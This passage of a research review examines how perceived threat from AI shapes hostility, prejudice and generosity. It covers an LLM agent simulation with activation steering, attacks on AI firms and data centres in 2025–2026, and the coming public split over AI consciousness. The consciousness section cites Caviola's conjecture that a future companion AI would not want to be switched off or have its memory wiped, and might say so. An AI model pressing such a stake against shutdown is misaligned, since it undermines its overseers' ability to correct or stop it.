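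The researchers varied the threat by repeatedly inserting statements into the text that guided what each agent noticed and remembered. One statement of realistic threat was "You strongly feel physically threatened by Group B", and a matching statement of symbolic threat described a threat to the agent's traditions. In different runs, agents received statements of realistic threat, symbolic threat, both or neither. The researchers counted hostile acts against the other group over three simulated days.

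Their statistical model gives coefficients of 0.33 for realistic threat, 0.16 for symbolic threat and −0.15 for the combination. If the model codes each threat as 1 when present and 0 when absent, the rate of hostile acts, compared with a town under no threat, is

e^(0.33R + 0.16S − 0.15RS)

where R stands for realistic threat and S for symbolic threat. This gives four values:

| | No symbolic threat | Symbolic threat |
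|---|---|---|
| No realistic threat | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| Realistic threat | 1.39 | 1.40 |

Realistic threat alone raised the rate of hostile acts by about 39%, and symbolic threat alone raised it by about 17%. Symbolic threat added almost nothing when realistic threat was present. In every version, hostility peaked early and then declined, even though the threatening statements continued.

Both threats also increased ingroup bias, the tendency to favour one's own group, and symbolic threat increased it more. Abdurahman and colleagues conclude that symbolic threat led to hostile acts only through this bias, whereas realistic threat also had a direct effect. But the evidence for this difference is limited. They estimated the direct effect of symbolic threat at almost exactly zero, with a 95% interval from −0.21 to 0.21, so it could have been as large as the 0.17 they found for realistic threat.

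Threatened agents also used more hateful language, but agents that talked this way were no more likely to commit hostile acts later. If people behave similarly, a rise in angry posts about AI would suggest that people feel threatened, but it would be a poor predictor of violence.

The researchers also examined the language model's activations, the internal numbers that represent the text it is processing. To get a signature of realistic threat, they averaged the activations for 120 short descriptions of realistic threat and subtracted the average for matching descriptions without a threat. They made a signature of symbolic threat in the same way, and a signature of hostility by comparing hostile and non-hostile replies. The two threat signatures were clearly distinct, and the statements used in the town produced the intended threat signatures.

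Abdurahman and colleagues then tested whether these internal states affect behaviour. Adding the hostility signature to the model's activations while it wrote raised the average hostility of its replies from 1.63 to 4.44 on a five-point scale. Signatures derived from the town's own threat statements had smaller effects (d = 0.55 for realistic threat and 0.78 for symbolic threat). So both kinds of threat caused hostility in the model, but these figures don't support the idea that realistic threat is the stronger cause. They warn that this technique can blur the details of a scene, which may be why the two threats ranked differently here than in the town.

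These results are strong evidence about a language model but much weaker evidence about people. The model was trained on human writing, which includes many stories of threatened people fighting back and probably textbooks on intergroup threat theory. The agents may behave as the theory predicts partly because the training data describes it. Abdurahman and colleagues found that the agents' hiring decisions showed biases similar to those in research on human discrimination, but the model could have learned those from its training data too.

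The agents were told that they felt threatened, whereas a person has to form that belief from evidence and may doubt it. A person thinking about attacking a data centre also has to consider the risk of prison. The 39% increase in hostile acts does not mean that violence rose by 39%, because "hostile act" is a broad category. In one example, an agent arrived late at a meeting, interrupted it and shouted about its plan to dismantle Group B.

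The simulation yields predictions that researchers could test on people. For example, someone who fears that AI will take their job and degrade their culture should be no more hostile than someone who fears only for their job. Abdurahman and colleagues present the method as an addition to research on humans, not a replacement for it.

### Friendly contact

Agents that had friendly or neutral contact with the other group committed fewer hostile acts in the following hour, even while the threatening statements continued. This contact arose as the agents went about their day and was not randomly assigned, so those that chatted with rivals may have been less hostile to begin with. The analysis controlled for hostile acts in the previous hour, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

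The evidence from people is better. *A meta-analytic test of intergroup contact theory* (2006) combined 713 samples from 515 studies and found that contact between groups typically reduces prejudice. The more rigorous studies found larger effects, which suggests that poor methods did not produce the result. People usually became more favourable to the whole outgroup as well as to the members they had met. According to a university's summary of the paper, contact works to an important degree by reducing anxiety and threat. This is some of the best support for the idea that reducing perceived threat reduces hostility, though prejudice is an attitude, not hostile behaviour.

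It is much less clear that contact with AI would help. Americans became more worried about AI in the year after ChatGPT came out, when many of them were using a chatbot for the first time, but the large amount of alarming news that year could also explain the rise. Gordon Allport, the psychologist who set out the contact theory in the 1950s, thought contact worked best between people of equal status who shared a goal. A chatbot works for its user, which makes it more like a servant than an equal.

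Contact may be more useful where the outgroup is human, as it is for residents who object to a developer's data centre. Keeping such groups apart might also reduce hostility. When Abdurahman and colleagues made the two groups in their town live separately, total hostility fell sharply, presumably because rivals seldom met. But separation did not protect everyone equally. In towns where one group made up 80% of the population, its members committed most of the hostile acts, especially when the groups lived apart.

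### Whether AI counts as an outgroup

Members of an ethnic group or a rival school recognise one another and may share a grievance, and their group has some status relative to others. AI systems do not obviously form such a group. A chatbot, a loan-scoring program and a warehouse robot have little in common except a label, and insulting one does not affect the others. Their status is also unclear, since people may look down on AI as a tool or fear it as a superior intelligence. This could matter because Riek and colleagues found that an outgroup's status affected some of the links between threat and attitudes.

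The theory may still hold for AI if people think of humans and AI as "us" and "them". Tajfel's participants favoured groups that existed only because an experimenter had announced them, so people do not need much to start thinking this way.

Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Did Artificial Intelligence Invade Humans?*, concluded that patients are less willing to choose treatment that involves AI. They asked 446 people to imagine an operation performed by surgeons, by surgeons with AI assistance or by an autonomous robot, and told everyone that the robots were as accurate as surgeons. Participants rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to choose the treatment. The averages were 4.47 for surgeons alone, 3.85 for surgeons with AI and 3.40 for the robot. The difference between surgeons alone and the robot was very large, with an effect size of about 1.2. People also felt more nervous,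 worried and afraid about the robot, but these feelings accounted for only about 17% of the drop.

In a second experiment, 330 people considered genetic screening. They were less willing to accept advice that came entirely from AI (an average of 3.63) than advice from a doctor who used AI (4.05). Zhou and colleagues measured four perceived threats that might explain the difference, and found that the two threats to the patient personally mattered more than the two threats to a group. The personal threats were that the system would leak or misuse the patient's data (realistic) and that it would overlook what was unusual about their case (symbolic). The group threats were that AI would take health workers' jobs (realistic) and that it would endanger the country's health care system (symbolic).

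This result fits poorly with the idea that patients saw a conflict between humans and machines, because threats to other humans should then have mattered a lot. But the comparison was uneven. The question about medical jobs concerned a group to which few patients belonged, and the experiments used only one question to measure symbolic threat to the group. They also did not directly measure whether patients saw AI as an outgroup. Patients could be nervous about AI, as they might be about an unfamiliar surgical technique, without regarding it as an enemy.

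Zhou and colleagues also measured willingness to use AI, so their finding is about the intention to avoid it. A patient who asks for a human surgeon does not necessarily want anyone to damage the robot. Avoidance is a different problem from conflict, though it can lose companies customers and keep patients from getting good treatment.

Even if people see AI as an outgroup, difference alone may not be enough to threaten them. Members of a dominant group can be surprisingly tolerant of newcomers with other customs, as long as they expect the newcomers to adopt the group's customs in time. They feel threatened when they expect the difference to last and their own group to stop setting the standard. By analogy, people might accept very alien machines as long as they expect the machines to follow human rules. That would fit the finding that AI seemed more harmful to people who had read about an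 independent Corion than to those who had read about a dependent one.

The analogy between immigrants and AI fails when the newcomers become more like the people around them. An immigrant who takes up local habits tends to reassure the neighbours, but a machine that acquires human traits can provoke distinctiveness threat, the sense that humans are becoming less distinct. If both ideas are right, the least threatening AI would follow human rules without seeming human.

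### Threats and attacks in 2025 and 2026

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and set a gate on fire. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports that police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas. He had allegedly gone on to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and told guards he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. According to court documents, he was carrying a text about AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction".

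The Molotov cocktail attack on the OpenAI CEO's San Francisco home is the clearest recent case in which fear of AI seems to have led to violence, but the cause is disputed. The accused pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that, according to his lawyer, he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time. Psychosis and a sincere fear of extinction could both have contributed.

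His earlier messages show how hard it is to tell an attitude from an intention. PauseAI, which campaigns against the dangers of AI, said he had posted about 34 messages on its forum over roughly two years. None explicitly called for violence, though the group had flagged one as ambiguous. He had also called for "Luigi'ing" technology executives, according to *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026), an analysis for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism. The term refers to the man accused of murdering the head of a health insurer. That comes closer to an intention, but people say such things online without meaning them.

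A South Korean man's threat in November 2026 illustrates the opposite risk, of taking words too seriously. Digital Journal's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) reports that he told Claude he would blow up Anthropic's California headquarters, apparently as a joke, after growing frustrated with the chatbot's answers.

Other attacks have concerned data centres, which house the computers that run AI. ACLED, an organisation that tracks political violence, reports in its *United States and Canada Overview* (2026) that on 6 April someone fired 13 shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor. Gibson was at home but unhurt, and a note on the doorstep read "No Data Centers". Nobody had identified the attacker when ACLED published the overview, so the note was the main evidence of motive. Local opponents of data centres mostly object to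 their use of power, water and land, so this is a realistic threat, but it has little to do with whether machines think or feel.

Most opposition to data centres has been peaceful. ACLED counted close to 75 demonstrations against them in the first months of 2026. In Festus, Missouri, voters removed all four council members up for re-election after the city approved a data centre. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) reports that by September local officials were receiving threats and police were arresting residents at public meetings. People can be arrested at a meeting for refusing to leave, so these arrests are not evidence of violence.

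That month about ten people smashed the windows of a building belonging to Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and sprayed graffiti on it. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026), citing the Canadian broadcasters CBC and CTV, reports that one slogan was "burn the data centers" and that vandals also damaged an AI company's building nearby. Police questioned a woman and released her without conditions. The reason for the attack is not clear from the slogan.

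Attackers in Europe have explained their motives at greater length. In November 2025 an anarchist cell set fire to the construction site of an AI data centre in Meudon, France, and accused the company behind it of complicity in surveillance and genocide. In January 2026 the Vulkangruppe, a German anarchist network, claimed an attack on power cables that left 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses in Berlin without electricity. Its stated aim was to disrupt the fossil fuel industry and AI's energy-intensive data centres. Lubrano found some coordination among recent attacks on technology, but no single campaign.

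The Vulkangruppe's hostility came before fear of AI. The group has attacked railways, power lines and other technology at least 13 times since 2011, more than a decade before ChatGPT was released. AI cannot have started this campaign, though it may have provided new targets and arguments. Reassuring people about chatbots would therefore not prevent the group's next attack.

These cases cannot show how often fear of AI leads to violence. Lubrano notes that nobody has a comprehensive database of anti-technology attacks, and the Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* cautions that the two incidents of April 2026 do not establish a unified movement. But such violence must be very rare. Quinnipiac's poll suggests that 38% of the roughly 270 million American adults, or about 100 million people, are "very concerned" that AI could threaten human survival,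 and almost none of them have attacked anyone.

Fear could still matter a great deal for the few people who attack AI companies. Even if very worried people were ten times as likely as others to do so, almost none of them would, and a survey of ordinary size would not detect the difference. Something else must separate the attackers from everyone who shares their fear. One possibility, raised in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026), is desperation, which talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can create. This is plausible because people who think they can still vote out a council have less reason to turn to violence, but the experiments on AI and perceived threat have not tested this hypothesis.

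The victims and targets in these cases were people, their homes, and the buildings and cables that technology depends on. Drawing on recent research, Lubrano suggests that people direct their anger at executives and buildings they can see because it is hard to say who is responsible when an AI system does harm, and because they can't physically attack an algorithm. If so, conflict between people and AI may look like conflict among people, even when the attacker's complaint is about AI.

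Because so few fearful people are dangerous, fear is also a very poor way to identify those who are. If 20 of those 100 million very worried Americans were prepared to attack someone, police who watched the whole group would be watching about five million harmless people for every dangerous one. US law enforcement agencies warned in May 2026 of possible extremism linked to AI. The OECD's *US Law Enforcement Warns of Potential Anti-Tech Extremism Linked to AI* (2026) raises the concern that such surveillance may infringe the rights of people who have only voiced their worries. Lubrano warns that treating lawful critics as extremists could confirm their belief that technology is a means of controlling them and push some of them towards violence.

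## Whether fear of AI unites people or divides them

Fear of AI can change how people treat one another, and researchers have made two conflicting predictions about how. One is that a common outsider may remind people how much they share, so that a neighbour of another religion seems more similar to them when compared with a robot. The other, from realistic group conflict theory, is that people who expect jobs to become scarce may become hostile to those competing for the remaining jobs. Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans think AI is developing too quickly, but polls cannot settle the question because people can share a worry and still dislike each other.

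### Evidence that robots bring people together

Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) make the main case for unity in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* They start from the common ingroup identity model, according to which people become less prejudiced towards an outgroup when they think of it and themselves as parts of one larger group. The largest group is humanity, and they call a sense of closeness to all humans "panhumanism". They reason that Christians and Muslims have different beliefs, but that the flesh and blood they share is obvious when both are compared with a robot.

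In their first study, 181 people recruited online rated how anxious they felt about robots and about four outgroups: immigrants and people of another race, religion or sexual orientation. They also said which groups they would refuse to live near, and how much they agreed with statements such as the claim that immigrants could be as well off as Americans if they tried harder. People who were more anxious about robots were slightly less prejudiced on all three measures, with correlations between −0.16 and −0.25.

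The analysis may have helped to produce this pattern. Before running regressions to confirm it, Jackson and colleagues subtracted each person's average answer from their individual answers. This corrects for the tendency of some people to give high ratings to everything, but it also forces a person who scores high on one item to score low on others. This can create a negative correlation between unrelated fears.

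The other five studies were experiments, which don't have this problem.

| Study | People | What the robot group did | What the comparison group did | Result in the robot group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 323 | Read "Robots: Here to Stay?", about robots taking jobs | Read "Robots: Just a Fad?" | Anxious about 12% of the outgroups, not 17% |
| 3 | 599 | Rated a humanoid robot and the four outgroups for roles such as doctor or child's spouse | Rated only the outgroups | Rated outgroups 7.7 points higher out of 100 |
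| 4 | 729 | Divided bonuses in an imaginary community of humans and robots | Did the same for humans only | Gave Black workers $1.29 less than white workers, not $4.67 less |
| 5 | 583 | Wrote about the growing robot workforce | Wrote about an anxious moment or about breakfast | No less prejudiced |
| 6 | 607 | Read that robots may soon marry people, take jobs and run for office | Read a neutral introduction | Rated outgroups 5.2 points higher out of 100 |

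Study 2 had small effects (d of about 0.2) that barely reached statistical significance on two of its three measures and did not reach it on the third. It also had no neutral article for comparison, so the article describing robots as a fad could have increased prejudice, rather than the other article reducing it.

Study 3 had a larger effect, but there is a more mundane explanation for it. Someone who has just imagined a robot marrying their daughter may rate an immigrant more favorably by comparison, even if their feelings about immigrants have not changed.

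Study 4 came closest to measuring behaviour. Each participant acted as treasurer and shared an imaginary $3,000 in bonuses among 30 workers, with a limit of $200 each. The gap between white and Black workers' bonuses shrank by more than chance would easily explain, but any change in the smaller gap between white and Asian workers could easily have been chance. Even the larger gap was under $5, compared with an average bonus of $100.

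Studies 5 and 6 tested whether panhumanism explains the effect. In Study 5, participants sorted 12 groups, including Catholics, immigrants and left-wing extremists, into a box that included themselves or one that didn't. Those who had written about robots put an average of one more group in their own box than the other participants did, and people who included more groups were less prejudiced. But those who had written about robots were no less prejudiced than the other participants. Jackson and colleagues suspect this was due to chance or to their unusual sorting task, which may have distracted people from what they had just written.

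In Study 6, participants chose from pairs of circles to show how far they overlapped with humanity. Reading about robots raised this score by 0.65 points, and each extra point went with a rating of outgroups 3.16 points higher. Panhumanism therefore accounts for about

0.65 × 3.16 ≈ 2.1 points

of the 5.2-point effect, or 40%. The results were similar for white, Black and Hispanic Americans. However, the text asked readers to "consider how you might feel about other humans" if robots became common, which is a strong hint about what the researchers wanted to find.

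Across the studies by Jackson and colleagues, the reduction in prejudice had an average effect size of 0.26. But they also report that, among 37 countries, those that had automated fastest over 42 years had larger increases in open prejudice, partly because unemployment had risen.

### Evidence that automation turns people against immigrants

Gamez-Djokic and Waytz (2020), in *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration*, found the opposite pattern in 12 studies with 31,581 people. Seven used existing US and European surveys conducted between 1986 and 2017. People who thought automation was worse for workers tended to have more negative attitudes towards immigrants. The Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?* reports that this link held after the researchers allowed for political ideology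 and for worry about other threats to jobs, such as inflation and companies moving work abroad.

Both this correlation and the seemingly contradictory one in Jackson's first study could be right. Anxious people may worry about both robots and immigrants, so the two fears go together in ordinary survey answers. Once researchers subtract each person's general level of anxiety, they are measuring which fear bothers that person more, and someone preoccupied with robots may worry less about immigrants as a result. Controlling for other job worries should have removed some of this general anxiety from Gamez-Djokic and Waytz's surveys, but probably not all of it.

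Four more studies, some of them experiments, linked concern about automation to support for stricter immigration policies. Perceived threat from immigrants, both realistic and symbolic, statistically explained part of the link. A worker might expect more competition for the remaining jobs, which is a realistic threat, and might also feel that the country no longer rewards hard work and that immigrants will not restore what it has lost, which is a symbolic one. But the realistic threat scale included the statement that immigrants should be eligible for the same health care benefits as Americans who cannot pay. This is itself an opinion about policy, so it is not surprising that it was linked to other policy opinions.

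The last study was an experiment on discrimination. Participants imagined a company that needed to cut costs, either by restructuring departments or by automating tasks, and decided what percentage of each kind of worker to lay off. They laid off a greater percentage of immigrants when the company was automating than when it was restructuring. This is a good comparison because people lose their jobs in both versions. But participants may have assumed that immigrants did the work that was easiest to automate, and that assumption could explain the difference without any increase in hostility.

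### Blame and voting

People may blame immigrants for losses that machines caused. *Misattributed blame* (2021) found, using the 2016 American National Election Studies, a nationally representative survey, that workers at higher risk of automation were more likely to favour restrictions on immigration and oppose free trade agreements. Buzzelli (2023), in *Automation, Globalization and the (Mis)perception of Risks*, reached a similar conclusion about people who lose out from automation in six advanced economies, and suggests that loss of status explains it. Both studies compare different people, so they cannot show that automation changed anyone's views.

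Mistaken blame is probably not the whole problem, because telling people about automation does not seem to help. Jackson and colleagues argue that unemployment may reduce prejudice only if people know that robots caused it. But Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) describes three studies in which the political scientist Baobao Zhang told people about the threat that automation posed to jobs, and their views on immigration and trade did not change. In Gamez-Djokic and Waytz's surveys, people who blamed automation were also more hostile to immigrants.

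Some people may want protection from both immigration and automation. In the survey experiment in *Let Man Have Dominion*, perceived threat to status from automation increased support for restrictions on both immigration and technology. A politician could therefore campaign against robots and foreigners together without losing votes on one issue by raising the other.

Haddad notes that economic shocks can increase support for either left-wing or right-wing populists. He showed 1,002 American white-collar workers videos that presented AI as a threat to jobs or as a productivity tool, then asked about redistribution and regulation. Such workers matter because chatbots can do office work that earlier industrial robots could not. The vote against councillors in Festus was about a data centre, so it is weak evidence of how a town would vote after losing its jobs to AI.

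### Giving and helping

People can also become less generous without becoming more prejudiced. *Perceived Robot Threats Reduce Pro-Social Tendencies* (Xu, Zhang and Yu, 2025, *Acta Psychologica Sinica*) tests in eight studies whether people who feel threatened by robots are less inclined to help others.

The first study used answers from 27,901 people in 28 European countries, collected in 2017 for Eurobarometer, the European Union's opinion survey. People who saw more threat from robots tended to live in countries where fewer people gave money, volunteered or helped strangers. The large sample makes this evidence look stronger than it is, because the study has only 28 measurements of giving, one for each country. Every Lithuanian in the data scored 16 and every Irish person 53, whatever they personally gave.

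National wealth explains most of the raw correlation, which was −0.125. Wealth had a correlation of 0.81 with giving and −0.12 with perceived threat to jobs, so by itself it would produce a correlation between threat and giving of about

0.81 × (−0.12) ≈ −0.10

After the researchers allowed for wealth, inequality and other factors, one extra point of fear on a four-point scale went with living in a country that scored half a point lower out of 100. Inequality also matters because workers in more unequal countries see more threat to jobs, as Shoss and Ciarlante found in the same survey (*Are Robots/AI Viewed as More of a Workforce Threat in Unequal Societies?*). Xu and colleagues acknowledge in their preprint, *Perceived Robot Threat Reduces Prosocial Tendencies* (2024), that using national scores may have misled them about individuals.

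Their second study is better. It used a 2012 Eurobarometer survey of 26,751 people in 27 countries that asked the same people about both robots and humanitarian aid outside the EU. Those who felt more threatened by robots supported aid slightly less, with a correlation of −0.15, and the link held when comparing people within the same country. However, one of the four questions on aid asked how much people knew about it, so a low score may partly reflect lack of knowledge rather than unwillingness to help.

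The researchers then turned to collective anxiety, which is worry about the future of one's group, in this case humanity. Such worry can lead people to cooperate, as they sometimes do after disasters, or to put themselves first. Xu and colleagues expected selfishness because people think robots make jobs scarcer and because the losses will fall unequally. They also suggest that people do not see robots as having full minds, so they cannot properly treat robots as an enemy and instead look for scapegoats among humans. In a questionnaire with 148 people, those who felt more threatened by robots were more anxious about humanity and less inclined to help.

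Five experiments followed.

| People | How the researchers varied threat | Result in the high-threat group |
|---|---|---|
| 270 | Videos of capable or clumsy robots | Less willing to help (5.20 out of 7, compared with 5.44) |
| 270 | Writing about robots as threats or as assistants | Less likely to help in everyday situations (4.86, compared with 5.11) |
| 400 | Articles saying robots would or would not take jobs | Less willing to help an outgroup member (3.76, compared with 4.26), no change for an ingroup member |
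| 270 | The same kind of articles | Less willing to help (5.60, compared with 5.79) |
| 161 | Writing about robots as threats or as assistants | Wrote letters to poor children that were 41% shorter |

The first two experiments both had an effect size of about 0.28, and in both the high-threat group was more anxious about humanity's future. The second also tested Jackson's explanation, panhumanism, using the same kind of overlapping circles. Panhumanism did not explain the effect. If anything, the estimate suggested that threat weakened panhumanism and so made people less helpful. Worry about losing one's own job seemed to matter when the researchers examined it alone, but not when they accounted for collective anxiety.

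The letters are the only measure of actual behaviour. They varied greatly in length, so a few long ones could have shifted the average. The difference was also no longer clearly significant once the researchers controlled for how people saw robots.

All five experiments found effects in the same direction, but the statistical evidence is weaker than that agreement suggests. Xu and colleagues designed four of them to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect of the size they expected. If the effect were that large, about three in four experiments should produce a p-value below 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that big less than once in 100 tries. For the overall effect of threat on helping, none of the four did, and their p-values ranged from 0.02 to 0.07. The real effect is probably smaller than the researchers planned for, and may be smaller than the one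 they reported.

Fear of robots may also make people more accepting of inequality. PsyPost's *As robots threaten our jobs and identity, people seek comfort* describes three experiments in which perceived threat from robots increased people's preference for social hierarchy. The effect was weaker when society seemed able to manage robots. If that result holds up, competent government might limit this acceptance of inequality even where it does not reduce the fear.

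### When AI does the discriminating

AI can also affect relations between groups by treating one of them unfairly. In *When AI is sexist*, Akay, Kanero and Bagci (2026) asked 337 people in Türkiye and 342 in the United States to read an invented news report about AI discriminating against women, human experts or officials doing so, or an unrelated subject.

In both countries, people rated discrimination by AI as less threatening to women than discrimination by humans. In Türkiye, the average threat ratings out of 7 were 4.52 for AI, 5.56 for humans and 3.26 for the unrelated report. Akay and colleagues suspect that people see less intention in a machine. They acknowledge that readers may instead have assumed that AI discriminates less often, and they tested neither explanation.

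The reports had no clear overall effect on attitudes to feminists, or on willingness to protest, donate or sign a petition for women's equal treatment. They also had no clear overall effect on attitudes to women, which the researchers measured only in the United States. But American men viewed women less favourably after reading about human discrimination (5.67 out of 7) than after reading the unrelated report (6.37). Those who read about AI discrimination averaged 6.27. The researchers had not predicted this pattern, and only 136 men took part across the three versions, so it may not replicate.

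Bias by AI might therefore provoke less backlash between men and women, but people might also do less to stop it. But perceived threat here meant harm to women, which is different from the fear that robots will take one's job, since a man can think an algorithm harms women without feeling threatened himself.

### Why the results disagree

Jackson and colleagues offer an explanation for the conflict. People see other humans as more alike when they think of robots as a distinct kind of being, such as humanoids in a factory, but as competitors when they think of automation as an economic change, such as self-checkout machines in a shop.

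| Study | What people thought about | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson and colleagues, Study 3 | A humanoid robot as doctor or in-law | Ratings of outgroups | More favourable |
| Jackson and colleagues, Study 4 | Robots living and working beside humans | Imaginary bonuses | Smaller racial gap |
| Jackson and colleagues, Study 2 | Robots taking jobs | Anxiety about outgroups | Less anxiety |
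| Xu and colleagues, article experiment | Robots taking jobs | Willingness to help an outgroup member | Less willing |
| Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, layoff experiment | Technology replacing staff | Imaginary layoffs | More immigrants laid off |

This explanation fits the first two rows and the last, but not the middle two. Xu and colleagues adapted their articles from Jackson's, so people in both experiments read either that robots would take jobs or that robots were a fad, yet the two experiments got opposite results.

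Several other differences could explain the reversal. Xu's article also described robots as a real threat to humans, whereas Jackson's may have been less alarming. The participants came from different online platforms and probably from different countries. Jackson's participants judged whole categories of people, such as immigrants, while each of Xu's participants named one individual from an outgroup, who could have been a disliked colleague. They also judged whether helping that person mattered, which is a different question from whether the person made them anxious.

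The type of measure probably explains more than the type of robot. People can feel closer to humanity or say that a Muslim would make a good doctor without giving anything up, whereas helping takes time and a layoff leaves someone without a job. People may sincerely feel that all humans are alike and still protect their own group when resources are scarce. Jackson's bonus game is a partial exception because participants had a fixed budget, but everyone in that community already had a job and a basic salary.

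On this reading, fear of AI could unite people while job losses are only predicted and divide them once the losses happen. The 37-country data are consistent with this, since prejudice rose partly with unemployment. But countries that automate quickly also differ in many other ways, and no experiment followed people beyond a single session.

AI may also fail to become a common outsider if people see it as racially white. The Russell Sage Foundation's *The Whiteness of AI and Its Implications for Employment Outcomes* describes ongoing research by Gamez-Djokic and Waytz into whether they do. If many people see AI this way, it could seem to belong to one human group more than to others, and might deepen racial divisions rather than ease them.

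### An experiment that could decide

A better experiment would separately vary whether the AI is human-like and whether jobs are scarce. Two groups would read about humanoid robots with names and personalities, and two about software that does the same work. In each pair, one group would read that everyone displaced had found an equally good job, and the other that there was now one job for every two applicants. A fifth group would read about something unrelated, to show whether each version raised or lowered prejudice.

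Everyone would then rate several outgroups and divide real money between a stranger from their own group and a stranger from another, as Tajfel's participants did. If a common outsider unites people, those who read about humanoids should divide the money more equally than the fifth group, even when jobs are scarce. If competition matters more, scarcity should make people favour their own group whatever the robot is like. Reading about humanoids might also improve the ratings without making the division of money more equal, which would mean that people feel more united but don't act on that feeling when money is involved.

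The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting that scarcity changes the effect of robot type by 0.2 standard deviations, each of the four main groups needs about

4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 780 people

or more than 3,100 altogether, plus the fifth group. None of the experiments on robots and prejudice described above had even a quarter of that number.

Even then, reading about a lost job is different from losing one. A large employer that planned to introduce AI agents office by office could choose the order at random, and researchers could survey staff before and after. They could ask about immigrants, willingness to help colleagues and voting intentions, and compare offices that had the agents with those still waiting. They could also ask who was to blame, to see whether people who knew that AI had taken the work still became hostile to each other.

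## Whether people will come into conflict over AI consciousness

If people come into conflict over whether AI can feel, those who believe that chatbots suffer may see users who treat chatbots carelessly as cruel. Those users may think that the believers have been fooled by an imitation of feeling.

### Why people might take sides

In *AI rights will divide us*, Lucius Caviola argues that people will change their minds about AI at different times. He expects a period of confusion in which some become convinced that AI is sentient and deserves rights, while others find the idea too costly or too risky. His 2026 revision of the essay, *AI Consciousness Will Divide Society*, lists political polarisation and unstable regulation among the dangers. According to Hohmann's *Sentient AI*, Jonathan Birch similarly fears that people could split into two camps, one that perceives future AI as sentient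 and one that perceives it as unfeeling.

Attachment to AI companions is the strongest force on the side of AI rights. Caviola notes that millions of people talk every day to companion chatbots such as Replika, and that many say they are in a romantic relationship with one. He expects future companions to know their users well and share their values. Some users will want a partner with real feelings, which gives companies a reason to try to build one. A companion with human wishes would not want its owner to switch it off or wipe its memory, and it might say so. A user who has been friends with it for five years is unlikely to base their response on a theory of consciousness. Other people will object to mistreating AI on principle, just as some people who have never kept farm animals object to factory farming.

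However, some people have financial reasons to oppose giving AI freedom or better treatment. A company that owns its AI workers keeps everything they earn, and it would lose that income if they owned themselves. Customers may not want to pay more so that AI can live well. People who worry about losing control of AI have a separate reason to refuse it freedom. Some people also simply prefer their own kind. Caviola calls the tendency to put biological beings ahead of digital ones "substratism", and thinks it may be as hard to change as the tendency to put humans ahead of animals.

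The same person may refuse to delete an AI companion but not care how a company treats the program that checks his tax return. Caviola expects companies to look after the systems that customers talk to and neglect the ones in the background, much as people pamper dogs and ignore farm animals. If so, activists would be campaigning for systems that most people never interact with.

How bitter the dispute becomes will also depend on which rights people are arguing about. A rule against tormenting chatbots would take nothing from most people. But companies would lose their AI workforce if AIs owned themselves, and humans could lose their majority if AIs could vote. Realistic group conflict theory predicts more hostility over self-ownership and voting, because these rights would take something scarce from one side.

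### Why consciousness resists proof

Many disputes fade once the evidence becomes overwhelming, but the dispute over AI consciousness may not if Comșa is right that researchers cannot yet settle whether a machine is conscious. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel begins his book *AI and Consciousness* by saying that neither experts nor his readers know the answer.

Researchers can study consciousness in humans by starting from what people report. For example, they flash a word on a screen so briefly that volunteers see it only some of the time, then compare brain activity when volunteers say they saw the word and when they say they didn't. The difference is a candidate for a neural correlate of consciousness. This method depends on trusting the volunteers' reports, and a chatbot's reports do not deserve the same trust.

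The philosopher David Chalmers has asked what a computational correlate of consciousness (a pattern of computation that accompanies it) would look like. According to *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI*, a newsletter on digital minds, he cautions that any correlate general enough to cover all systems is far more speculative than what we know about humans. Proposing one also requires assuming that what a system is made of doesn't matter, which is disputed. The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks it does matter. *The Vatican, AI legal personhood, and Claude's constitution* describes his prize-winning essay, in which he argues that consciousness is a property of living systems and not of computation. Someone who agrees with Seth could accept every observation about a silicon system that behaved exactly like a person and still deny that it felt anything.

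Weak evidence leaves people roughly where they started. Suppose that a new test is twice as likely to come out positive if an AI is conscious as if it isn't, and that it comes out positive. Someone who thought consciousness was as likely as not had odds of 1 to 1, and should now have odds of

1 × 2 = 2 to 1, or about 67%

Someone who began at 1% should move to only 2%. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, the median member of the public would need to be 67% confident that an AI had subjective experience before giving it at least some moral consideration. The same test result therefore brings the first person to that threshold but leaves the person who began at 1% far below it. Reaching the threshold from 1% would take evidence about 200 times as likely if the AI were conscious as if it were not, which nobody has.

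### How divided the public is

In the 2024 AIMS survey of Americans, 17% said that sentient AI already existed, 45% said it did not and 38% were not sure. Pauketat and colleagues also asked whether it could ever exist, and 35% said yes, 25% no and 40% were not sure. If two people from this survey met at random, the chance that one believed in existing sentient AI and the other rejected it would be

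2 × 0.17 × 0.45 ≈ 0.15

In most of the remaining pairs, at least one person would be unsure.

The share of Americans who think some AI is sentient has hardly changed, from 18% in 2021 to 17% in November 2026, according to the Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026). More people saw emotions and feelings in AI in 2023, after the first popular chatbots came out, but the figures had fallen back by 2026. Comșa writes that the public is increasingly ready to see consciousness in AI, and cites work by Colombatto and Fleming in which most Americans allowed some possibility that language models were conscious. Both results can be right, because people more readily say that an AI might be conscious than that it is.

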